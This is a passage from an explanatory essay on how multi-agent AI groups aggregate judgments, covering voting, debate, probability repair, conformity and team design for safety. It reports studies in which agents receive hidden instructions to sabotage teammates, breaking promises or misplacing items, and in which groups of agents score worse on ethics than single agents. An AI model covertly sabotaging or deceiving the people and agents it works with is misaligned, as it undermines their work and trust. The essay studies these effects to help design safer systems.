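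The dilemma doesn't always arise. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority judgments stay consistent if the agents can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Reviewers who differ only in how strict they are would meet this condition, but a correctness specialist and a security specialist, like B and C, may not.

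### When an honest vote isn't the best vote

The jury theorem assumes that each agent votes for what its own evidence suggests. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that voting this way can be a mistake even when all the voters want the same result. A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, so a voter should consider how the others must have voted for that to happen.

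Suppose a program is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of three agents, A, B and C, runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. The group releases the program only if all three approve. C gets a bad result. Its vote matters only if A and B both approve, which, if they vote honestly, means they both got good results. Given two good results and one bad one, the program is 70% likely to be good, so C should approve despite its own result.

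If all three agents vote honestly, the group makes the right decision 65.8% of the time. If C always approves, this rises to 70%. But if all three reason this way and approve everything, the group is right only half the time. The group again needs a way to give identical agents different roles.

Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that when voters share one objective, the best combination of voting strategies is always an equilibrium, as it is in any common-payoff game. Poor combinations can also be equilibria. For example, if all three agents reject every program, none of them can get one released by changing only its own vote.

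For a designer, changing the rule is easier than teaching agents to vote strategically. With a majority rule in this example, honest voting is right 78.4% of the time, and no agent can raise that rate by changing only its own vote. More generally, the agents can report their test results and let a program compute the decision.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Agents often report probabilities, and these can conflict in a similar way. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four specialists that each estimated the probability that a different sector would produce the largest IPO of an American AI start-up in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model labs, applications and everything else, so exactly one had to produce it, but the four probabilities added up to 2.50. Each specialist had answered a sensible question about its own sector, and none knew that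 the four answers had to sum to 1.

Kotawala proves that consistent parts are certain to combine consistently only if no constraint links the answers of different agents. Where there is one, the size of the clash is the distance from the combined answers to the nearest set of probabilities that obeys it. For m outcomes of which exactly one will happen, this is usually

|sum of the probabilities − 1| / √m

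or 0.75 in the example. The repair is to move to that nearest set by subtracting the same amount from every probability, with an adjustment if any would fall below zero. If the four answers were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the excess of 1.5 would take 0.375 off each, leaving 0.525, 0.325, 0.125 and 0.025.

When the true probabilities satisfy the constraint, the repaired answers are always at least as close to them in squared distance as the original answers were. The repaired answers can still be badly wrong, because the repair lowers the probability from the specialist who was right by as much as the probability from the one who exaggerated.

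In tests that assigned related questions at random to four mid-range models, the answers clashed in 94% of cases where exactly one outcome could happen. A panel of stronger models clashed in 98%, although the average clash was 39% smaller. Other remedies did less well than the calculation:

- Letting the models search the web made the average clash slightly larger, at 0.283 instead of 0.260.
- Having another model combine the answers cut it from 0.214 to 0.028, but made 7 of 100 cases worse.
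- Showing the specialists the constraint and one another's answers cut it from 0.519 to 0.298 on 20 difficult cases.

The comparison favours the calculation because Kotawala gave it the constraint in exact form. In a long free-form conversation, someone would first have to notice that four answers are about the same event. The practical benefit also depends on who uses the numbers. It was clear for a bettor who staked in proportion to the raw probabilities, but almost vanished for bettors whose method already corrected the total.

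Averaging avoids the clash. If every agent estimates every outcome and each agent's estimates sum to 1, the averages also sum to 1. This requires each of the four agents to answer four questions instead of one. Averaging also keeps the three release judgments consistent, at 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for both. The contradiction returns only if the group rounds each figure to yes or no.

### Teams that talk their expert down

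Voting and averaging give a strong agent no more influence than a weak one. Discussion might correct this if the other agents can tell who knows best. To test whether it does, Pappu and colleagues had four agents answer privately, share their answers with the group and discuss them for four rounds, speaking in random order. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority decided.

One set of tasks came from research on human teams. In the best-known task, a crew has crashed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by their value for survival. The researchers gave one agent the official explanations of each item's usefulness, which made it the expert. A ranking's error is the total number of places by which its items differ from their official positions.

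| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Choosing a student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Naming the expert hardly helped in the survival tasks, even when the prompt told the other agents to adopt the expert's ranking and avoid compromise. When all four agents had the expert's information, the team's error on the Moon task was 16.2, close to that of one expert, so the discussion itself was not the problem. With a named expert, an automatically improved prompt brought the error down to 16.8 by telling the agents to copy the expert exactly, which leaves little reason to have a team. Across teams of two, four and eight, the gap between the team and its expert grew with team size on every task.

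To find out why, the researchers had a language model label the turns in about 30 conversations per task. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. On the Moon task, the gap was larger when non-experts proposed a middle position (a correlation of 0.55) and when the expert gave way (0.58), and smaller when non-experts deferred (−0.44). The student election task showed the same pattern more strongly, but the correlations for the survival-at-sea task were weak enough to be chance. Part of the link may run the other way, because a team that starts far from the expert has more to compromise about. The agents were small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

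#### What the 41% gap compares

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, comes from a different experiment, in which teams of four models with unequal skills answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Every team except the one for MATH-500 included stronger models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The hardest benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

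| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best individual | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28% and its best member, GPT-5, scored 29%, a difference of one question in a hundred, which is too small to be meaningful. The 41.1% is the team's relative shortfall, (47.5 − 28) / 47.5, against an ideal selector that picks a correct member on every question where there is one. No member scored 47.5%. The 41.1% comes from teams that weren't told who the expert was, although the abstract attributes it to teams that were. For teams that were told, the same calculation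 gives 24%.

Teams with a named expert beat their best individual on four of the five benchmarks. That comparison favors the teams, because the researchers used the answer key to decide which agent to name on each question. Even with that help, the team scored only 36% on Humanity's Last Exam, where a program that returned the named agent's answer would have scored about 47.5%. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the headline: teams make poor use of good information about who is right, but they don't generally fall far below their best member on these benchmarks.

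#### Why a saboteur did little damage

In another test, one agent received the worst possible ranking and an instruction to make the team do badly, but the team's error barely rose. A team that averages its members' rankings limits the influence of any single agent, without having to judge whether that agent is an expert or a saboteur. Suppose three agents rank an item ninth and an expert ranks it first. The average moves the item only to seventh. If the fourth agent is instead a saboteur who ranks the item last, at fifteenth, the average is 10.5. In both cases, the fourth agent moves the result a quarter of the way from the others' ranking to its own.

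Pappu and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it directly, and they ran each saboteur condition only three times. The worst possible ranking is also easy to distrust, so a saboteur that altered one important item and gave a plausible reason might do better. Two or three saboteurs working together would move the average much further.

### Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

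Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that voting accounts for nearly all of the improvement from "multi-agent debate", where agents read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds and then vote. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a two-round debate averaged 73.8%, and a vote on the first answers without any debate averaged 76.9%. Adding more rounds of debate lowered the scores.

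Much of voting's lead over debate comes from one benchmark of simple arithmetic, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, both methods scored about 73%. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting still led by 2.5 points without the arithmetic benchmark. Debate also takes more computation, so voting is preferable even when the two score the same.

Choi and colleagues also offer a proof. In their model, each agent keeps a weight for every answer and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time a peer gives it. Say an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, and hears from a peer that is right with probability 0.7. Its new belief in the right answer is 8/11 with probability 0.7 and 7/11 with probability 0.3, and

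0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

The belief is a martingale, meaning that it doesn't change on average. Debate may still make the agents more alike, which weakens the final vote for the same reason that copying does.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If agents can follow an argument and see that it is correct, right answers will persuade them more often than wrong ones, and the average belief in the right answer will rise. Most later papers focus on this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief drifts towards the truth if confident agents are more likely to be right and their peers give them more weight. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) produces the same drift by training agents to criticise what they read more effectively. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the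 neutral result alongside an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a vote. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the agents.

The most useful account for a designer comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*. They split the effect of discussion into three parts:

gain over voting = outvoted right answers that it rescues + right answers that nobody had at first − right majorities that it spoils

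In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the vote is right on 70, a minority has the right answer on 15, and nobody has it on the remaining 15. If discussion leads the group to adopt the minority's right answer on 6 questions, find a right answer nobody had on 1, and abandon the vote's right answer on 4, the group scores 3 points higher than the vote. If the group abandons 8 right answers instead of 4, it scores 1 point lower.

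This explains why the experiments disagree. Five copies of one small model seldom include a stronger member that the others outvote, and they aren't good at recognising one. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was grouped with three models that scored between 12.5% and 15%. They usually outvoted it when it was correct, so a plain vote scored 14%. Discussion raised the score to 28%. But when models only had to judge whether an answer was correct, *SLMJury* (2026) found no debate that beat its strongest member.

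Zhao and colleagues compared debate with voting, with a budget of 20 answers each. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% across eight tests and voting averaged 71.6%. Most of the difference comes from 60 questions about moral judgments, on which debate scored 50% and voting 30%. Without those questions, debate leads by 0.8 points. Discussion seems to help modestly with capable models, and more when the agents differ in skill.

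### Choosing a rule

If a program can check answers, the group doesn't need a vote. With five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time, at least one is right 99.8% of the time, and a reliable test will find the correct answer. A majority vote is right 84% of the time. When the agents copy one another on half the questions, testing succeeds 85% of the time and voting 77%. A designer with a good test should therefore look for agents that make different attempts, even if some of them are weaker on average.

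A language model is a less reliable checker than a test because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agents. Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to mark one another's answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially models from its own company. Running the code or looking up the original document avoids this problem.

Without a way to check answers, the best method of combining judgments depends mainly on how much the agents differ in accuracy. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and four others 60%, all independently. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, 11 percentage points less than the strong agent alone. If errors are independent, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the strong agent and 0.41 for each of the others. The four weaker agents have a combined weight of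 1.62, so the best weighted vote always follows the strong agent. It would take six weaker agents, all agreeing, to overrule it.

Weighting judgments helps little when agents of similar skill make the same errors. Kohli weighted the nine models by accuracy and raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Deferring to the best agent takes less computation and often works as well, provided that the designer identifies that agent on separate questions and checks that it is also best on the kind of question at hand. Having a program return that agent's answer is more dependable than asking the others to defer, as the teams with a named expert showed.

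A vote makes sense when the agents are about equally good, their errors differ and nobody knows which agent is best on a given question. It doesn't have to be a majority vote. Suppose five reviewers each independently approve 80% of good programs and 25% of bad ones.

| Approvals needed | Good programs released | Bad programs released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Almost 100% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 10% |
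| 4 of 5 | 74% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.1% |

If a bad release does much more harm than a delay, requiring four approvals may be better than requiring three. In Li and Hai's data, choosing the threshold by how much harm each mistake does cut the average loss from 60.3 to 52.5, compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for correlated errors cut it to 50.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighing the two mistakes, which a designer can do without measuring any correlations. The correlations matter more for a strict rule meant to keep out rare disasters. The 0.1% in the last row assumes independent reviewers, but five copies of one model would approve many of the same bad programs.

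## What changing individual agents does to the group

A designer can also keep the approval rule and find better reviewers. Suppose five reviewers who each approve 80% of good programs and 25% of bad ones are replaced by five who each approve 90% and 10%. If a release needs three approvals, the share of good programs the group lets through rises from 94% to 99%, and the share of bad ones falls from 10% to 0.9%. Better agents may make no difference, however, to a pair stuck on the old file format.

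### Nothing left to improve in either agent

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, offer a way to tell such cases apart. In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each hand a decision to their own agent, and the agents' choices then affect one another. An outcome can be bad because an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, which is a problem of control, or because the agents work badly together, which is a problem of cooperation. Either problem can come from differing preferences or from a lack of skill. That makes four things to measure, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

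- **Individual alignment** compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It equals 1 minus half the distance between their payoff functions, after rescaling both so that the units don't matter. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best reply. If the others' choices leave it able to get anything from 0 to 10 and it gets 9, it scores 0.9.
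- **Collective alignment** compares each agent's preferences with the average payoff of all the agents, giving more weight to agents with more at stake. It reaches 1 only if they all have the same preferences.
- **Collective capability** is how far the agents get from the worst Nash equilibrium towards the best possible outcome, after allowing for their individual errors.

The main theorem limits how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best they could have had:

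loss ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R

The first term is the loss from agents wanting something different from their principals. IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment, m̂ᵢ is how much principal i has at stake, n is the number of agents, and K is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The second term covers the agents' skill. CC is their collective capability, w\* is the best average payoff they could reach, w₀ is what they get in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the worst they might get given the size of their individual errors. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. R is a remainder that disappears when all the agents have the same preferences.

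With one shared objective, everyone has the same payoff. The first term and R are then zero, r is 1, and the bound becomes

loss ≤ (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)

In the file-format game, w\* is 10. In the worst equilibrium, both agents choose at random, so w₀ is 3.75. Two agents that both choose the old format get 6, which gives them a collective capability of (6 − 3.75)/(10 − 3.75) = 0.36. They make no individual errors, so the bound is 0.64 × 6.25 = 4, which is exactly what they lose. They score 1 on the other three measures, so a designer could not make them better aligned or individually more capable.

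The bound doesn't predict this loss. Sourbut and colleagues define collective capability by the payoff the agents reach, so with a shared objective the bound only rearranges that definition. The more useful result is that the four measures are independent, so any combination of their values occurs in some game. Perfect scores for every agent tested separately therefore don't determine how well the agents will do together.

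Individual errors can greatly reduce the group's result, though. Suppose thirty agents contribute to one result, and each mistake cuts its value by 99%. Each agent always does best by doing its own part correctly, so the only equilibrium is the team optimum. But if each agent makes a mistake 5% of the time, the average result is worth only about 22% of the best one. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises this to 74%, so training the agents would be the right fix for a task like this. Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that there are games in which every equilibrium is ideal, yet agents that fall slightly short of their best replies can end up almost as badly off as possible.

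In practice, it is hard to tell which kind of task one has. In simulated games, the researchers could estimate alignment fairly well from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Their estimates of capability were much worse, even though they assumed they could watch the agents acting both alone and together.

### One upgrade, three tasks

The ethics gap that Shen and colleagues found between groups and single agents gives a direct test of how much a better model helps. They repeated their Claude Opus 4.1 experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model whose developer had specifically evaluated its safety as an agent. A smaller gap could mean that the newer model was more cautious everywhere, or that something had changed in how its copies worked together. To separate the two, they fitted

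score = constant + β₁ · group + β₂ · newer + β₃ · (group × newer)

where "group" is 1 for a group and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between groups and single agents is β₁ with the old model and β₁ + β₃ with the new one. The upgrade changes a single agent's score by β₂. If it helped groups and single agents equally, β₃ would be zero. If it removed the gap, β₃ would be −β₁. The table shows the results for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

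| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) | Change for a single agent (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

In the consulting and sepsis tasks, the upgrade almost closed the ethics gap between groups and single agents while hardly changing the single agents. But the groups also lost most of their business advantage, which fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in consulting and from 0.163 to 0.013 in the sepsis task. The upgrade therefore wouldn't have given a designer both the groups' business results and the single agents' ethics.

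In news recommendation, better agents made a better group, but the group still scored lower on ethics than one of its members working alone. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, single agents and groups both gained 0.213, so the gap between them stayed the same size. A group of Opus 4.5 agents scored 0.071 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Shen and colleagues conclude that the newer model's better alignment did not transfer to the group, which is a confusing way to describe these results.

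It isn't clear why the two programming tasks had such different results, since both used a project manager that handed out tickets. The comparison also doesn't show what in Opus 4.5 made the difference, because it differs from Opus 4.1 in much more than safety training. Results from other models don't settle the question either, since Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, while OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap even when the researchers graded them against OpenAI's own published guidelines.

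### A small push that does nothing

Sometimes a change to every agent has almost no effect on the group until it passes a certain size. This can happen when agents tend to follow the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, describe such agents with a formula from the physics of magnets. An agent choosing between A and B picks A with probability

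P(A) = (1 + tanh(β(m + h))) / 2

Here m is the group's lean, the share of agents on A minus the share on B, so it runs from −1 (everyone on B) to 1 (everyone on A). The number h is the agent's own bias towards A, and β is how strongly it reacts to the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A large group settles where the agents' choices reproduce the lean they are responding to:

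m = tanh(β(m + h))

Suppose β = 1.5 and h = 0.07. An agent that sees an evenly split group then picks A 55% of the time. If the group starts evenly split, this slight preference compounds until about 95% of the agents are on A. But if everyone starts on B, the first agent to reconsider sees a unanimous group and has only about a 6% chance of switching. The group settles with 90% of its agents on B, even though they slightly prefer A. This happens whenever more than about 61% of the agents start on B.

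The table shows where a group that started on B ends up after a designer trains or prompts every agent to favor A slightly more.

| Agent's chance of picking A when the group is evenly split | Share of the group that stays on B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 55% | 90% |
| 58% | 87% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 61% | 4% |

Moving each agent from 50% to 60% shifts only 11 of every 100 agents. Moving them to 61% shifts nearly all the rest, because the state in which most agents hold B no longer exists. A designer who tested a moderate change and saw little improvement might wrongly conclude that the agents' preferences don't matter.

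Making the agents less conformist would also remove the stuck state. With the same bias, it disappears when β falls from 1.5 to about 1.27, and when β is 1 or less, it can't exist whatever the bias. In a finite group, the stuck state can last a very long time but isn't strictly permanent, because enough agents could switch by chance at the same time.

#### Which models got stuck

To test the formula, De Marzo and colleagues gave groups of 50 copies of one model a choice between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of the opinions all the others supported and chose which one to support. It had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, with a few like "cats" and "dogs". The formula fitted nearly all combinations of model and opinion pair well.

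Groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved to gender self-identification. When 90% of the agents started on biological sex classification, almost every group stayed there. When 70% did, some groups settled on one opinion and some on the other.

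Other combinations of model and pair had no stuck state. On "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model reached renewable energy from every starting point. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, also recovered every time on the pair where Gemma groups got stuck. According to the fitted formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the formula by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, and it correctly predicted whether most groups would stay there or recover.

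A temporary disturbance could also have a lasting effect. When 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 Gemma agents and were later removed, the group kept the opinion they had pushed it into. But on the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. Retraining or removing a faulty agent may therefore not undo its effect on the others.

More capable models may be more prone to this. In each of the three model families that De Marzo and colleagues compared, the larger model tended to follow the majority more closely, although the difference was pronounced in only one.

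These experiments do not closely resemble a team working on a task. The agents gave no reasons, had no shared result to aim for, and ran with their reasoning switched off or at its minimum where the model had such a setting. "Misaligned" here means only that a group held the opposite opinion to the one it would have chosen from an even split, which is harmless when the choice is between cats and dogs. The bias h describes an agent facing a divided group, and an agent that sees no other opinions might choose differently. The fitted values changed somewhat with the wording of the prompt, enough to move some pairs across the threshold.

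Some groups follow their majority less strongly. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed copies of three small models on a grid and asked each copy whether it would like to be a "yes" or a "no", showing it only its four neighbours' answers. The agents' own bias, usually towards "yes", far outweighed their neighbours' influence. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness setting, four unanimous neighbours counted for about half as much as the agent's own preference. As the randomness of the models' output rose, the groups became disordered gradually, without a true tipping point. With agents like these, a designer could expect a change in each agent's bias to affect the group's answers fairly directly. However, the question had no content, so the agents had little besides habit on which to base an answer.

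### Conventions that no agent started with

In the experiments so far, the agents already had opinions at the start. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that start without a convention and have to settle on one. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and has no information about the rest of the group.

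In groups of 24, the result often differed from what the agents preferred at the start:

- A slight initial preference could become much stronger. 
- Agents with no initial preference could reliably settle on one particular word.
- A group could settle on the word its members had initially disfavoured. Single copies of Llama 3.1 70B preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

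The reversals can happen because an agent's first choice is separate from how it reacts to later encounters. A model may open with one word but give it up easily after a mismatch, which a test of its opening choice would not reveal. On the pair "her" and "his", agents running on four different models had nearly identical initial tendencies, yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

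Larger groups also settle on the same word more often, because a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group but average out in a large one. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, large Llama groups never settled on a word. A designer who tests a team of ten may see mixed results and conclude that the agents have no consistent leaning, even though a team of a thousand would always choose the same word.

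Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then simulated groups from those probabilities instead of running thousands of live models. The simulations closely matched direct runs in the cases they compared. All four models are from 2024 or early 2025, and choosing between two words is much simpler than agreeing on how to build something. If a team only needs its members to match, either word would do, so the result counts as a failure only if one convention is worse than the other.

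### Safety instructions in English and Japanese

Changing agents' instructions is easier than retraining them, and it often has the expected effect. Shen and colleagues told some members of 90 consulting groups with varying structures to ignore ethics. Groups with a larger share of members who did not receive that instruction scored higher on ethics and lower on business.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a case in which the effect seemed to reverse. (Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment.) Ten agents running on Llama 3.3 70B played residents of a facility under an authority figure who became increasingly coercive, including sexually. In each run, none, two, five, eight or all ten agents were told to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under pressure. This instruction was always in English, but the agents talked in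 Japanese in half of the 150 runs and in English in the rest.

Fukui scored each run by counting keywords:

index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

with each part standardised so that they count equally. A higher index is supposed to mean a worse outcome. In English, the average fell from 1.27 with no instructed agents to −1.22 with ten. The first two instructed agents produced nearly two fifths of that improvement. In Japanese, the average rose from −0.52 to 1.00.

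The transcripts suggest this happened because the instructed Japanese-speaking agents followed their instructions in a way that didn't confront anyone. In Japanese, about 89% of the protective statements appealed to group harmony, for example by urging everyone to support one another, whether or not the agents had the safety instruction. In English, only 41% did, and agents more often defended a particular person or proposed a way out.

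Fukui then added an instruction to address people by name and consider what each of them needed. In Japanese, the agents mentioned individuals much more often, and the number of group words per reference to an individual fell from 310 to 43. But 86% of their protective speech was still about harmony, and some agents put a name in front of the same appeal to protect everyone together. The index didn't improve and, if anything, got slightly worse. An instruction can change how agents phrase things without changing what they do for one another, so a designer needs to measure the outcome as well as compliance.

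The evidence for the reversal is thin. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, showed no statistically significant change in Japanese. In English, their results moved in the same direction as Llama's, but only GPT-4o-mini's change was significant. Fukui also ran the Llama test in 16 languages and grouped them by whether the index fell, which it did in eight. Across the other eight combined, the index rose slightly but not significantly, so the instruction seems to have been mostly ineffective there.

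The difference between the two sets of languages also came entirely from the count of private thoughts. Sexual content and protective speech responded to the instruction in much the same way in both. An agent that writes down more private thoughts when someone is being coerced isn't obviously doing worse. The evidence comes from a single scenario, in which the agents had no common task, and from keyword counts that can miss indirect language. The original Japanese result was also an unexpected finding in an exploratory study designed to test other hypotheses, so reproducing it with a different measure would make it more convincing. It is still a good reason to test a group in the language it will use.

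### One bad cook in a team of four

Most of these changes applied to many agents at once, but Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) changed only one in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini worked in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where they had three minutes to serve as much onion and tomato soup as they could. Two fetched ingredients, one chopped them and carried them to the pots, and one cooked and served. They could chat while they worked. In most runs, one of the two fetchers had a hidden instruction to misbehave, which it did on about 30% of the relevant steps.

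| Hidden instruction | Soups served | Step (of 250) at which a teammate first commented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | – |
| Agree to one job in the chat, then do another | 6.0 | 47 |
| Take over other agents' jobs | 6.3 | 42 |
| Leave half-prepared items in inconvenient places | 4.7 | 77 |

The agent that misplaced items reduced the team's output by more than a third, and it was the only one of the three to cause a statistically significant loss in all three kitchen layouts. The agent that broke its promises caused a significant loss in one layout. The agent that took over others' jobs caused no significant loss in any layout, perhaps because it was still doing useful work. The pattern was similar with models from Google and Alibaba.

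The saboteur in Pappu and colleagues' ranking task did little damage because the team in effect averaged its members' views. In the kitchen task, averaging can't make up for a missing ingredient. Each step depends on the one before it, so one agent can hold up the other three.

Teammates could notice a problem and still fail to fix it. In 97% of the runs with misplaced items, a teammate eventually addressed a complaint or correction to the responsible agent, but only 31% of runs had a message that also described what had gone wrong. More often, the others kept repeating a request, such as asking the agent to bring the tomato. They could see that it was missing, but the cause lay several steps earlier. With the agent that broke its promises, 61% of runs included a message that both addressed the agent and described the problem, and the team recovered better. In nearly half of the corrections,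 the speaker took over the job itself. Only covering for the altered agent could help, because nothing the others said could change its behaviour.

Heo and colleagues also instructed the other three agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown and tell that agent what to do. This raised output when a teammate was misplacing items, and raised it modestly when one was taking over jobs. In teams with no altered member, it cut output by 37.5%. The agents mistook ordinary delays for someone's failure, and every accusation interrupted both the speaker and the agent it addressed. The instruction's value therefore depends on how often a team has a bad member, and most teams probably seldom have one.

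A more powerful model didn't reliably help either. Teams without an altered member served 4.6 soups with GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, 7.4 with the mini version and 6.9 with the full model. The last difference could be chance, but in the logs of early runs the full model seemed to spend more of its limited turns deliberating in the chat. The kitchen task needs quick, simple actions, and the larger model might well do better on a task with harder individual steps. The altered agent also had the same position in all the main runs. In a small trial with the other positions, misplacing items was still the most damaging behaviour, but teammates took much longer to notice when the altered agent was the one that chopped or the one that cooked.

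## Steering the group through its structure and rules

A designer who can't retrain a harmful agent can still change the environment it works in. If the kitchen program prevented agents from putting food down outside the preparation area, the agent that misplaced ingredients couldn't do any harm that way, whatever its hidden instruction. Unlike an instruction, a rule built into the environment also constrains agents that forget it or disagree with it.

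The table lists what a designer can change about a group as a whole, and what each change can do that instructing one agent can't.

| What the designer sets | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Who talks to whom | Keep a mistake away from agents that would have copied it |
| Who speaks or acts first | Let later agents adapt to a choice instead of guessing it |
| Who sees what | Make a check independent, because an agent can't lean on a document it can't open |
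| Shared records | Let agents build on work they never saw happen |
| Required steps | Block an action until its conditions hold |
| Who decides | Settle a clash once, including a clash between two agents' parts |
| Incentives | Change which actions pay off for every agent while they learn |

### One agent in charge of safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of such changes. It reuses the sepsis and news tasks on which Shen and colleagues found that groups did worse than single agents on ethics. The team of agents has a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager splits the job into eight modules and hands them out, but can't edit files. The coders share a workspace but can't message one another. The researchers tested five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, with about 30 runs for each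 combination of model and arrangement.

In the sepsis task, the finished program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so catching 27 cases costs at least

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program can meet both goals, so each team has to choose between them. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. In the news task, it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

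Srinivasan and colleagues tried these changes to the ordinary team:

- **Group chat.** All nine agents can post to one channel, where the manager announces who is doing what.
- **Review.** No module counts as finished until a reviewer approves it. The reviewer is a dedicated agent, another coder or the manager. In some versions, reviewers also have to judge the safety of the whole system.
- **Responsibility.** Every coder is responsible for the system's safety, or coders report concerns to the manager, or one coder becomes the safety lead and may change any file.
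- **Safety document.** The manager writes down the safety requirements for the whole system before splitting the job, and every coder receives them.
- **Safety document and safety lead together.**

The table shows how many percentage points some of these changes added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The last row shows the difference when one agent does the whole job.

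| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the document and the lead was the most reliable change. It more than closed the gap to the single agent on sepsis and closed about two thirds of it on news. The lead alone worked well on sepsis but made no clear difference on news. No form of review reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had to consider the whole system. That requirement goes further than the approval step that failed in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

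Making every coder responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, although they were told, in much the same words as the safety lead, to fix any safety problem they saw, wherever it came from. The difference is probably that testing the whole system was the lead's own job, while the other coders each had a module to finish first.

#### What the gain costs

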